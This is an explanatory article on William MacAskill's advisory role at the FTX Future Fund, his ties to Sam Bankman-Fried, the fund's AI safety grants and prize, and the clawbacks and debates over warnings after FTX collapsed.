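# William MacAskill and the FTX Future Fund: his advisory role and its aftermath

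## MacAskill, Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund before the collapse

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that operated from February to November 2022, funded mostly by Sam Bankman-Fried, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its stated purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and its priorities included the safe development of artificial intelligence. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill advised it. The fund ended when FTX collapsed, and Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

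The fund came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Some members "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income.

MacAskill is one of the movement's founders. He helped start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity; the careers charity 80,000 Hours; and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which promotes the movement. Nick Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, is also a philosopher by training. According to *Nick Beckstead*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he co-founded the first US chapter of Giving What We Can as a graduate student and wrote a dissertation that counts as an early contribution to longtermism.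 He then went to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to EA, where he oversaw much of its work on global catastrophic risks.

### From a lunch in Boston to FTX

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), probably in 2012. MacAskill gave that year both before and after the collapse, but TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, gives 2013.

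In a 2024 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, MacAskill described how he met Bankman-Fried. He was touring universities with a talk on careers, and someone put him in touch with Bankman-Fried, who had been active on a forum about utilitarian ethics. They had lunch before the talk and discussed what Bankman-Fried might do with his life, including earning to give, politics and journalism. Bankman-Fried's parents, both law professors at Stanford, had raised him as a consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their results), which MacAskill had never come across before. About six months later they met again at a vegan conference, and Bankman-Fried said he had an internship at Jane Street, a trading firm. MacAskill was impressed, because many people agreed with his talks and then did nothing.

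It is harder to say how much the advice mattered. According to TIME, MacAskill convinced Bankman-Fried to take a finance job and give the money away. MacAskill's own remarks from 2022 are similar. In one profile, he attributes Bankman-Fried's giving "in significant part" to their meeting, according to a compilation of his public comments on Bankman-Fried before the collapse, made by an employee of Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works. His later account is compatible with this but gives more weight to what Bankman-Fried already believed, since the forum Bankman-Fried came from had been discussing earning to give. MacAskill still describes himself as Bankman-Fried's first in-person contact with the movement, and in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), a post on the EA Forum, he writes that this fact horrifies him.

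Bankman-Fried seems to have followed the advice. MacAskill did not know how much he was donating at Jane Street but thought half his income plausible, mainly for animal welfare, with some for EA organisations. Then, in the autumn of 2017, he co-founded the crypto trading firm Alameda Research with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of CEA. (MacAskill has dated the firm to the end of 2016, with an "I think" attached. Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried's bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction* agrees with TIME on 2017.)

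Alameda relied on the EA movement for staff and money from the start. Its founders planned to donate half of the profits to EA causes, and Naia Bouscal, a former engineer, told TIME that almost everyone who joined early was an effective altruist and had come for that reason. Two donors from the movement supplied the first money. Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether, and Luke Ding, who used to trade currencies, put in $6 million. People who knew the firm said that without such donors it would have needed months to raise anything close to that, and on worse terms.

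Bankman-Fried also sat on the board of CEA's US charity. He kept the seat through a 2018 management dispute in which much of Alameda's staff left, and gave it up in 2019. MacAskill says this happened mid-year, as part of a board reform. Bankman-Fried had started FTX, an exchange where other people could trade cryptocurrency, that spring.

The two men then drifted apart, and MacAskill recalls no contact during 2020. He got back in touch early in 2021, after it became public that Bankman-Fried was worth billions, to ask whether he still intended to keep his pledge to give the money away. Bankman-Fried said he did, but that he probably wouldn't start giving on a serious scale for some years.

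### The fund and MacAskill's place in it

Beckstead left Open Philanthropy in November 2021 to become chief executive of the FTX Foundation, Bankman-Fried's philanthropic body. When MacAskill met the two of them late that year, Bankman-Fried was talking about giving away roughly $100 million over the next year and many billions later.

The Future Fund was the foundation's longtermist branch. In its launch announcement, the fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and could, in principle, distribute up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Bankman-Fried was the foundation's main donor, with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, all senior figures at FTX or Alameda. The fund's areas of interest included AI, pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers.

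The announcement named a team of four: Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. Avital Balwit had joined by the time the team resigned in November. The staff was very small for the sums involved, and the fund planned to decentralise. It held an open call for proposals, which drew about 1,700 applications, and gave budgets to outside "regrantors", who recommended grants of their own choosing. The fund described the year as a series of bold tests of ways to give money away quickly and at scale.

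The announcement did not distinguish MacAskill from the other members apart from Beckstead. He says he was an "unpaid and part-time" adviser who tried the role out in January 2022 and kept it for the rest of the year. On Clearer Thinking he described the work as mostly high-level strategy: which programmes to run, and how to divide money between AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. He also advised on whom to hire and how fast, and staff could bring problems to him.

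According to an August 2022 *New Yorker* profile, excerpted in the Forethought compilation, Bankman-Fried offered MacAskill a "generous" six-figure salary, and MacAskill replied that he would only redistribute the money. This gives some support to his later statement that he worked unpaid, although the profile does not report that he refused the salary.

There is less evidence about how much time MacAskill gave the fund and how much authority he had. None of these accounts gives a figure for his hours or mentions a vote or veto over individual grants. He remarked in a 2022 interview that 90 percent of applications had been easy to reject, but an adviser could have learned that in conversation. One commenter on his 2024 post, writing from outside the fund, plausibly guessed from his interviews that he deferred to Beckstead. It is safest to say that MacAskill helped shape what the fund was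 for and who worked there, and that his influence over particular grants is unknown.

MacAskill also influenced the fund's name. Bankman-Fried wanted everything to carry the FTX Foundation label, but MacAskill thought it unwise to tie a charity to any company, especially a crypto company. He compared it to naming Open Philanthropy after Facebook. The fund got a separate brand, Future Fund, but the announcement still introduced it as the FTX Foundation's fund, and its website had FTX in the address.

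### Vouching for Bankman-Fried

MacAskill praised Bankman-Fried often in 2022. In a May interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he found himself "remarkably aligned with Sam", the remark that critics quote most. The host, Rob Wiblin, introduced MacAskill as both an adviser to the fund and a trustee of 80,000 Hours. TIME cited the phrase as a sign of his continuing support, alongside his comment that the fund could be "an enormous inflection point for EA".

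The fuller transcript in the Forethought compilation shows that the first remark was narrower than it sounds. Wiblin had asked MacAskill about disagreements with Bankman-Fried or Beckstead. MacAskill answered that he and Bankman-Fried both favoured a broad version of longtermism, on which many kinds of work besides preventing extinction can affect the distant future, but that Bankman-Fried was more "gung-ho" than he was. The alignment he described was about philosophy and strategy, not Bankman-Fried's character. He also expressed much admiration for Bankman-Fried in the interview, citing his decision to start FTX, which Bankman-Fried had given a 20 percent chance of success, as an example of the ambition that altruists should have.

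He also repeated, on at least four programmes, that Bankman-Fried meant to give away 99 percent of his wealth. He told Steven Levitt, the economist who hosts *People I (Mostly) Admire*, that Bankman-Fried was the biggest success story for earning to give. Levitt had asked whether people who go into banking to donate end up keeping the money. MacAskill replied that he used to have this "corruption worry" but that it did not seem to be holding up, at least among people deeply engaged in EA. He explains that he repeated the 99 percent figure because Bankman-Fried had told him this many times and he believed it.

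In a 2022 forum post on how effective altruism should handle its new wealth, MacAskill argued that people in visible positions should think about the signals they send, and wrote that it was "awesome" that Bankman-Fried was a vegan and drove a Toyota Corolla. Bankman-Fried was living in a penthouse in Albany, one of the most expensive resorts in the Bahamas. Critics accused MacAskill of knowingly misrepresenting how Bankman-Fried lived.

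MacAskill denies this in *Personal reflections on FTX*. He writes that the Bankman-Fried he saw on his visits dressed shabbily, cooked his own dinner and almost never took a day off. Bankman-Fried shared the penthouse with nine flatmates, and the living room doubled as an office. When MacAskill asked Singh about the penthouse, Singh told him that the company needed somewhere secure and attractive enough to bring staff over from the United States, and that Albany was more or less the only option. MacAskill adds that a tenth of a $30 million property is tiny compared with a $20 billion fortune, and compatible with giving away 99 percent. He has since listened again to an older interview in which Bankman-Fried said that he liked nice apartments, and he now doubts that Singh told him the whole story.

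The arithmetic is a fair answer about the giving plan, but a weaker defense of the Corolla example. MacAskill had presented the car to readers as an honest signal of frugality, and anyone who knew about the penthouse would have seen the car differently. In response to the charge of concealment, he points out that journalists had already described and filmed the penthouse.

In August 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, his book on longtermism, and celebrated with a dinner at Eleven Madison Park, a vegan restaurant in New York where the tasting menu cost $438 per person, according to TIME. His invitation named the host as "my friend, Sam Bankman-Fried". Since the collapse, MacAskill has said on Clearer Thinking that the two met one on one perhaps half a dozen times and otherwise in groups, and that he could not recall a time when they "hung out as friends". But in his written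 reflections he says he had thought the people at FTX who lied to him were "friends and allies". The two men probably had a working friendship, based almost entirely on talking about philanthropy.

During Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, MacAskill texted Musk and offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. He called Bankman-Fried "my collaborator" and said he had been interested in buying the company and improving it. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to the long-term future of humanity. The messages became public in the litigation over the takeover.

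Stuart Buck, a commenter on the EA Forum, later asked why anyone would think Twitter was a good use of several billion charitable dollars. MacAskill replied that Bankman-Fried saw it as an investment that would make more money to give away, and also believed that blockchain technology could help with content moderation. MacAskill had no strong view on either idea and only wanted Bankman-Fried and Musk to talk. He had his own reason for staying in contact with Musk, who had pledged to give away at least half his fortune, a gift that would have been worth more than $100 billion. Some readers reasonably thought that the introduction hardly needed defending, but MacAskill said little in his reply about why he had vouched for Bankman-Fried. He did admit more broadly that he was excited by Bankman-Fried, misjudged him badly, and hates having "at all helped improve his reputation".

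MacAskill does not think the movement ever set out to make Bankman-Fried its spokesman. He was apprehensive at first about a crypto billionaire in that role, but stopped worrying when the press coverage was so warm. He says the biggest thing he did to link the two names was to advise the fund and appear on its website.

While advising the fund, MacAskill was also a trustee of Effective Ventures (EV), the pair of British and American charities, formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, that housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and other EA organisations. He was also, by his own description, the best-known advocate of EA. The fund gave money to the charity he helped to govern, including $13.9 million for CEA by TIME's count. MacAskill has said he regrets being both a trustee and an adviser to the fund because it later made it much harder for him to defend the movement or help it understand what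 had happened. He wishes he had enlarged the board and left it as early as 2017 or 2018, well before the Future Fund existed.

### The collapse and the criminal case

In early November 2022 a leaked Alameda balance sheet set off a rush of withdrawals that FTX could not meet, because Bankman-Fried had moved billions of dollars of customers' money out of the exchange for his own uses, including Alameda's trading. FTX filed for bankruptcy within days, with more than $8 billion of customer funds missing and over a million people unable to withdraw their money. Ellison, Wang and Singh pleaded guilty. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried that December, and in November 2023 a New York jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years. In April 2026 Kaplan denied him a new trial, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion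 for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On 12 June the federal appeals court in Manhattan upheld the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). The judges called the government's evidence "conservatively stated, robust", AP (2026) reported. Bankman-Fried has also applied for a presidential pardon, which Donald Trump has said he will not grant, according to Bitcoin Magazine. In September 2026 he took his case to the US Supreme Court, Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026) reported, and again asked for a new trial.

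## The fund's AI safety grants and what became of them

The Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months, according to TIME. Most of the public detail about that money comes from the *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, a progress report that Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and two others on the team posted at the end of that month. By then the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and a fairly small part of that had gone to AI.

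### Three ways of giving money away

The team was most enthusiastic about regranting. Each regrantor had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, with most near the lower end. Regrantors found people or projects and recommended them to the fund. Staff checked each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the EA community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund then paid the grantee. It also paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants, and part of this pay depended on whether the fund later chose to back the same projects itself.

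The regranting programme began as a pilot with about 20 people in late February and grew in April to more than 100 regrantors, with over $100 million set aside for six months. More than 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. By mid-June, over half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their entire budgets and received more.

The FTX Future Fund did not plan to publish the regrantors' names. Several forum readers defended this, arguing that applicants might otherwise swamp the regrantors or tailor proposals to their tastes. One of them, Gavin, conceded that secrecy made nepotism and weak accountability more likely, but thought those risks were smaller.

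The fund also ran a more conventional open call, which anyone could apply to during the three weeks from 28 February. More than 1,700 people or groups applied, and the fund accepted 69 of them (4 percent). The June update gives the total awarded as both $26 million and $27 million. A first reviewer scored each application out of ten, and only 18 percent of those that scored six or more received money. The team had hoped to attract start-up founders from outside effective altruism, but most of the applications it liked came from people already in the movement or already working on these problems. It concluded that the call had gone somewhat worse than expected. A commenter objected, fairly, that three weeks is very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to come up with a project, so the call showed little about whether such founders exist.

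Staff also made grants on their own initiative. There were only 25, but they totaled about $73 million, more than half of all the money.

### What went to AI

| Channel | All grants | Value | AI grants | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrants | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| Total | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

(The team rounded its figures, which is why the columns don't quite add up.)

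AI accounted for 29 percent of the grants but only 15 percent of the money. The average AI grant was about $260,000, roughly half the average for the whole fund. Groups that build and support the effective altruism movement received $34 million, and work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million.

About a third of the regranted money went to AI, compared with about 7 percent of the staff-led money. So people outside the fund picked most of its AI grants, and staff approved them within days. MacAskill's advice on strategy may well have affected how much money was available for AI, but he probably had little to do with choosing most of the 76 recipients.

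The $20 million is also slightly less than what reached people working on AI safety. The fund gave $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. The fund must have counted this staff-led grant under another heading, because its only staff-led AI grant was worth $5 million.

The largest AI-related regrant the team described was $5 million to Ought, a non-profit building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The team was interested in how people might supervise AI systems by checking the steps of their reasoning as well as their answers. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million through the open call for himself, students and collaborators to work on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A regrant of up to $490,000 paid for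 the ML Safety Scholars Program, in which up to 100 students would spend nine weeks studying machine learning and technical safety. AI Impacts, a research group, got up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI experts when machines would outperform humans.

The fund also made many much smaller grants, including more than 20 of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety.

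*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post last updated in January 2024, uses the fund's own grants database to estimate its AI safety grants at about $32 million between February and August 2022. The post warns that this figure may be too high if the fund never paid many of the grants. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, a news summary from December 2022, gives a similar figure of $30 million for AI safety.

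### The AI Worldview Prize

On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund team offered large prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022), Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that their interest in AI rested on hard judgment calls that others had not scrutinised enough. They thought it quite possible that AI was a "misguided sideshow", that it deserved even more of their money, or that they were worrying about the wrong aspects of it.

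The contest was based on three probabilities. According to a footnote, they were Beckstead's own and not necessarily those of the team or its funders, so they can't be assumed to be MacAskill's forecasts.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its potential through loss of control of it | 15% | 7% | 35% |
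| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant, roughly, AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the world to a similar degree. An analysis that moved one of the probabilities to a threshold would earn $500,000. The top prize was $1.5 million, for moving either of the first two below 3 percent or above 75 percent. The fund also offered $200,000 prizes for work that became the standard reference or critique on one of the questions, and guaranteed at least six awards of $15,000 or more.

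Beckstead described the numbers as odds at which he would bet either way, not as the output of a tested model. His view of the danger largely followed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's analysis of AI systems that seek power. To estimate the timing, he combined several rough approaches, including a statistical starting point that gave about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 before considering any details of the technology. He then allowed for continued progress in hardware and algorithms, with somewhat more weight on the earlier decades. He held these views as head of the fund in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT.

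The fund would judge attempts to prove it wrong, which was an obvious weakness. The team acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. In response, the company Good Judgment would select a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, to read some of the most popular entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the large prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000, with at most one entrant paid this way per question. This was a real check, though the guaranteed payment was less than half the smallest of the large prizes.

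The contest was due to close on 23 December. The fund did not last that long.

### Grants to organisations connected to MacAskill

TIME found that about $33 million of the fund's money, roughly a fifth of the total it counted, went to organisations with ties to MacAskill. One was CEA, which he helped govern as a trustee of EV. The fund also gave $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes its own grants, and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. MacAskill sat on Longview's advisory board and chaired the institute's advisory board. TIME did not report that any of the money went to him personally.

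These ties vary in strength. A trustee is legally responsible for a charity, while an advisory board member usually has no control over its money. Longview was to pass its grant on to others, for research on global priorities, nuclear weapons policy and similar causes. The fund would also have struggled to find large longtermist organisations with no link to MacAskill, since he had helped to start so many of them.

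It is less clear how the fund handled the conflict. The checks it described were for recommendations from regrantors. By June it had given about $14 million to CEA and $15 million to Longview, and both were staff-led grants. The June update does not mention whether MacAskill stepped aside from those decisions, or that he had a position at either organisation, although he was one of its authors. He may have stayed out of them entirely. But a reader of the update had no way to know, and a sentence of disclosure would have been easy to add. (The British charity regulator later looked at how EV managed conflicts of interest.)

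### The resignations and the unpaid grants

On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's whole team resigned. In a public letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, including MacAskill, wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had been funding them. They did not yet know what had happened, but wrote that if FTX's leaders had engaged in deception, they condemned it in the strongest terms.

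In the letter, the team said it expected the fund to be unable to honour many grants it had already committed to, but gave no total. The five offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity and set up an email address for them. Beckstead later added a note to the prize announcement that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Beckstead suggested that contestants save their entries for a similar contest Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023. Open Philanthropy's in-house lawyers also put together guidance for charities affected by the bankruptcy.

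Grantees who had already received their money were also at risk. A bankrupt company's estate can often demand the return of payments made before the bankruptcy, which is known as a clawback. Donations are especially vulnerable because the company usually gets nothing of equal value in return. If it was also insolvent when it paid, the estate may be able to recover the money even from a recipient who did nothing wrong.

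### Clawbacks

The court appointed an independent examiner in 2024 to review the investigations into FTX. According to *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post from Open Philanthropy's legal team, FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. They pursued the largest first and decided that the smallest would cost more to pursue than they could bring in, though many people with grants under $50,000 had still received demand letters. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. These figures cover all of FTX's charitable giving, not just the Future Fund.

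AI safety organisations fared differently, depending largely on whether they had already spent the money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation, most of it unspent. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) announced that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC would set it aside and intended to return it unless something unexpected happened, such as customers getting all their money back. ARC admitted that this was an easy decision for an organisation with other willing donors. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative returned all of its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported that in October 2023 the FTX estate asked the court for help in getting information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety.

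Lightcone Infrastructure fared worst. It had spent or committed nearly all of its grants by the time FTX failed, and it says the estate rejected an early settlement offer without making a counter-offer. FTX and Alameda sued the Center for Applied Rationality, Lightcone's legal sponsor, on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The estate sought about $5 million, which it claimed had helped to buy a former hotel in Berkeley, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*. Lightcone's head disputes this in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, its fundraising appeal for 2025, writing that FTX never gave money directly for the hotel, though it did encourage Lightcone to expand aggressively.

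The two sides settled for $1.7 million, about half of what Lightcone had received, and legal fees came to another 15 percent. The settlement money came from Jaan Tallinn, who had lent Alameda much of its early capital, and from an organisation linked to his grantmaking. It was partly an advance. Tallinn will withhold half of his future donations to Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million, so Lightcone is in effect paying for its 2022 work out of later budgets.

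Individual grantees often faced uncertainty. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow’s Mite*, the blogger behind Aceso Under Glass describes receiving two grants totalling $33,000 in the summer of 2022 and having spent all but a fifth of the money by November. She did not consider the rest hers and wanted the estate to have it.

The deadline for new clawback suits in the US bankruptcy passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Most grantees the estate had not sued by then should be safe, unless they signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A commenter from New Zealand pointed out that other countries' laws may allow more time, six years in his case, though he doubted that anyone would pursue a small grant that far.

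### Effective Ventures pays everything back

The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, MacAskill's charity. In late 2023 it announced that its British and American arms had settled with the estate for $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American arm paid about $22.5 million and the British arm about $4.2 million.

The American charity paid back the 2022 money in full, whereas Lightcone later settled for half. One plausible explanation comes from a commenter in *Habryka's quick takes*, a thread started by Lightcone's head, who had read the court filings and thought the charity probably had no workable defence for that money. In return for full payment, the estate gave up its claims to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019, which would have been harder to win.

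Most of the American charity's FTX money had been for CEA and Longview, so a large part of the $33 million that TIME linked to MacAskill seems to have gone back to the estate. Effective Ventures said the settlement used only money that had come from FTX or that donors had knowingly provided for it. It did not name those donors in the announcement, but Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying.

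### The Anthropic stake

FTX made its best-known AI investment separately from the Future Fund's grants. In 2021 it put $500 million into Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). That was 25 times what the fund had given to AI by June 2022, and it bought shares that FTX could later sell. Some totals combine this investment with the fund's grants. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* puts the amount given or promised to over 70 AI organisations at more than $530 million, of which Anthropic accounts for $500 million.

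In 2024 the estate sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, which valued the whole stake at about $1.3 billion. The sale helped put the estate on course to repay customers the value of their accounts at the time of the bankruptcy, though not to compensate them for the later rise in the price of bitcoin.

### How large the fund was

The Future Fund's AI grants were large for their time. If *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* is right about the $32 million, the fund was committing about $60 million a year. Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder of AI safety in 2023, spent about $46 million that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Tallinn, spent about $30 million.

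The overview ends in 2023, so it doesn't allow a direct comparison with 2026. By 2023, though, governments and AI companies had begun to spend on a larger scale. In April of that year the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, roughly four times the Future Fund's AI safety grants.

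## What MacAskill and Beckstead were told about Bankman-Fried

In the spring of 2018, Alameda was a few months old and losing money. One of the people trying to introduce basic financial controls told TIME that Bankman-Fried had taken dangerous shortcuts and hidden many of them. Bouscal, the former engineer, said the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had.

In early April four executives called Bankman-Fried to a meeting at the firm's new office in Berkeley. They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive, and said they would quit if he refused. He sat in silence and then left, according to two people who were there. The next day he told them he was staying. All four resigned, and so did about half of the 30 employees. Mac Aulay, his co-founder, soon had to leave the United States because her visa depended on her job.

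In a planning document for the meeting, the executives accused Bankman-Fried of gross negligence, "misreporting numbers" and failing to tell investors how badly the firm was doing. They did not trust him to meet investors alone, and they wrote that he would lie for his own gain.

Ben West, who also quit that spring, describes Bankman-Fried less harshly. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, he writes that Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings, and that Alameda made less money in those months than it would have by holding bitcoin. But he disputes some of the evidence about Bankman-Fried's character. TIME reported that Bankman-Fried had broken a deal to keep only 40 percent of the firm, and West is more than 80 percent confident that the truth is more complicated. Alameda paid West cash for a stake that he and Bankman-Fried had only discussed,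 when most start-ups would have given him nothing.

### The case against the fund's leaders

TIME based its March 2023 investigation on interviews with seven people, most of them anonymous, and on emails and documents from the time. It reported that Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy before the April meeting and in the months after it. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. The sources say he and Beckstead heard repeatedly that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, that colleagues had caught him lying, and that he had inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates.

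By the end of 2018, senior figures in the movement were debating whether Bankman-Fried should stay on CEA's board. One of them wrote in an email that they had raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness directly with MacAskill, who had dismissed them as "rumor". The quotation is secondhand, and TIME did not publish the whole email. But the email was written years before FTX collapsed, so it was not an attempt to assign blame in hindsight.

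Some of this had come out within about a week of the bankruptcy. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) cited one person who said that CEA's trustees had considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda and taken no action. Mac Aulay had just tweeted that she and her colleagues resigned partly over "risk management and business ethics".

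TIME accused MacAskill and Beckstead of backing Bankman-Fried despite having good reason to doubt his honesty, and said MacAskill even vouched for him to Musk. It did not accuse either man of knowing about the fraud at FTX. None of the people who raised concerns say they warned of a specific crime, and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after those people had left.

Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who had profiled MacAskill for the *New Yorker*, reported a later warning in his December 2022 essay, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*. In July 2022 someone wrote in a private Slack channel for the movement's senior figures that a government official had spoken of investigating Bankman-Fried, and that in some circles he was known as "someone who regularly breaks laws to make money". A participant said the post drew very little response. The next day MacAskill suggested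 in the channel that Bankman-Fried could moderate a panel with Barack Obama. MacAskill told Lewis-Kraus that he did not recall seeing the warning.

The message was a weak tip. The official seems to have thought that Bankman-Fried was still on CEA's board, which he had left three years earlier, and Lewis-Kraus could not confirm that any federal investigation existed by July. He concedes that most people in the channel could not have checked the rumor. But he argues that the movement's leaders had strong incentives to look away, and that by doing so they let Bankman-Fried know that his conduct mattered less than his ideals and his money. In his view, they behaved about as well as Bankman-Fried's venture capital investors, although they thought of themselves as exceptional.

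Carla Zoe Cremer, then a doctoral student at Oxford, had criticised the movement's structure before the collapse. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an essay for Vox, she recalls saying on a podcast in May 2022 that effective altruism had a "great hunger for and blindness to power". She had also proposed protection for whistleblowers and more democratic decision-making. She told Lewis-Kraus that these reforms were not meant to catch any particular risk, because such risks are hard to predict, but she believed they would have made the crash less likely. According to a reader's summary, Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, she does not see longtermism or utilitarianism as the main cause. Her argument doesn't depend on what anyone told MacAskill. If she is right, the movement needed a safe way to report concerns to someone who did not depend on Bankman-Fried's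 money.

### MacAskill's answer

MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions during EV's investigation, and gave his account in April 2024. He writes in *Personal reflections on FTX* that he had no part in the Alameda dispute and heard about it only afterwards. People who had left Alameda described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and bad at handling conflict, and said he wanted to double down rather than accept a lower return. MacAskill now thinks this foreshadowed what happened at FTX. At the time, like the people who had left, he concluded that Alameda was a folly that would soon fail.

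On this subject, MacAskill most trusted an investor who had been closely involved in the dispute and who he thought largely sided with those who left. The investor kept investing in Alameda afterwards, though less than before, and told MacAskill there was no need to remove Bankman-Fried from CEA's board. This suggested to MacAskill that the dispute had been about whether the company was well run, not whether Bankman-Fried was someone to avoid.

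Then Alameda and FTX became very successful, and well-known investment firms backed FTX. It looked as though the doubters had misjudged Bankman-Fried or he had matured. Several of them have since told MacAskill that they thought so too. During 2022, some people with old grievances against Bankman-Fried advised the Future Fund, made grants for it or accepted money from it, and others traded on FTX. When people with job offers from the foundation asked early Alameda staff for advice, none of the staff warned them against taking the job, as far as MacAskill knows.

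A former employee whom MacAskill hardly knew makes this argument best, in a comment MacAskill quotes with permission. The commenter writes that what people knew in 2022 about bad behaviour was old, and had come with predictions of doom that events seemed to have disproved. The commenter "had just conceded epistemic defeat", and felt that saying anything harsher about Bankman-Fried would have meant refusing to learn from a mistake.

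MacAskill showed a draft of his summary to several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment, and they told him it was accurate. That is good evidence of what they thought and did. But he does not name them, so readers can't tell whether Mac Aulay was among them, and only she could confirm what she said to him in private.

### Dishonesty or bad management

The complaints MacAskill remembers are all about how Bankman-Fried ran a company, but TIME's sources say MacAskill also heard about lying. A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out the discrepancy and asked whether anyone had raised ethical concerns with him, but he did not reply there.

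The sources say that MacAskill heard about Bankman-Fried's relationships with subordinates. MacAskill contradicted this on Clearer Thinking, saying that he had not heard about them in connection with the split and knew of only one person at early Alameda whom Bankman-Fried had dated.

The people who left don't agree on how much the split was about ethics. Some forum readers, relying on Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite*, thought the executives quit because Bankman-Fried would not tell investors about $4 million that Alameda had misplaced. West looked up the agenda for the buyout meeting and found no mention of the missing money. Another commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* cited an allegation that Bankman-Fried agreed not to leave a trading program running unattended and then left it running anyway. The commenter thought "management dispute" was too mild for a quarrel with someone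 who breaks agreements. People probably left for different reasons, and MacAskill may have heard mainly from those whose reasons were commercial.

Still, someone probably told him that Bankman-Fried could not be trusted. Several people told TIME that this happened, and the "rumor" email supports their accounts. It is much less clear how specific the warnings were. One forum commenter argued that lying to investors is practically the definition of fraud, so anyone who knew what the executives had written in the 2018 planning document had grounds to suspect fraud at Alameda before FTX existed. But TIME does not report that MacAskill or Beckstead ever saw the document.

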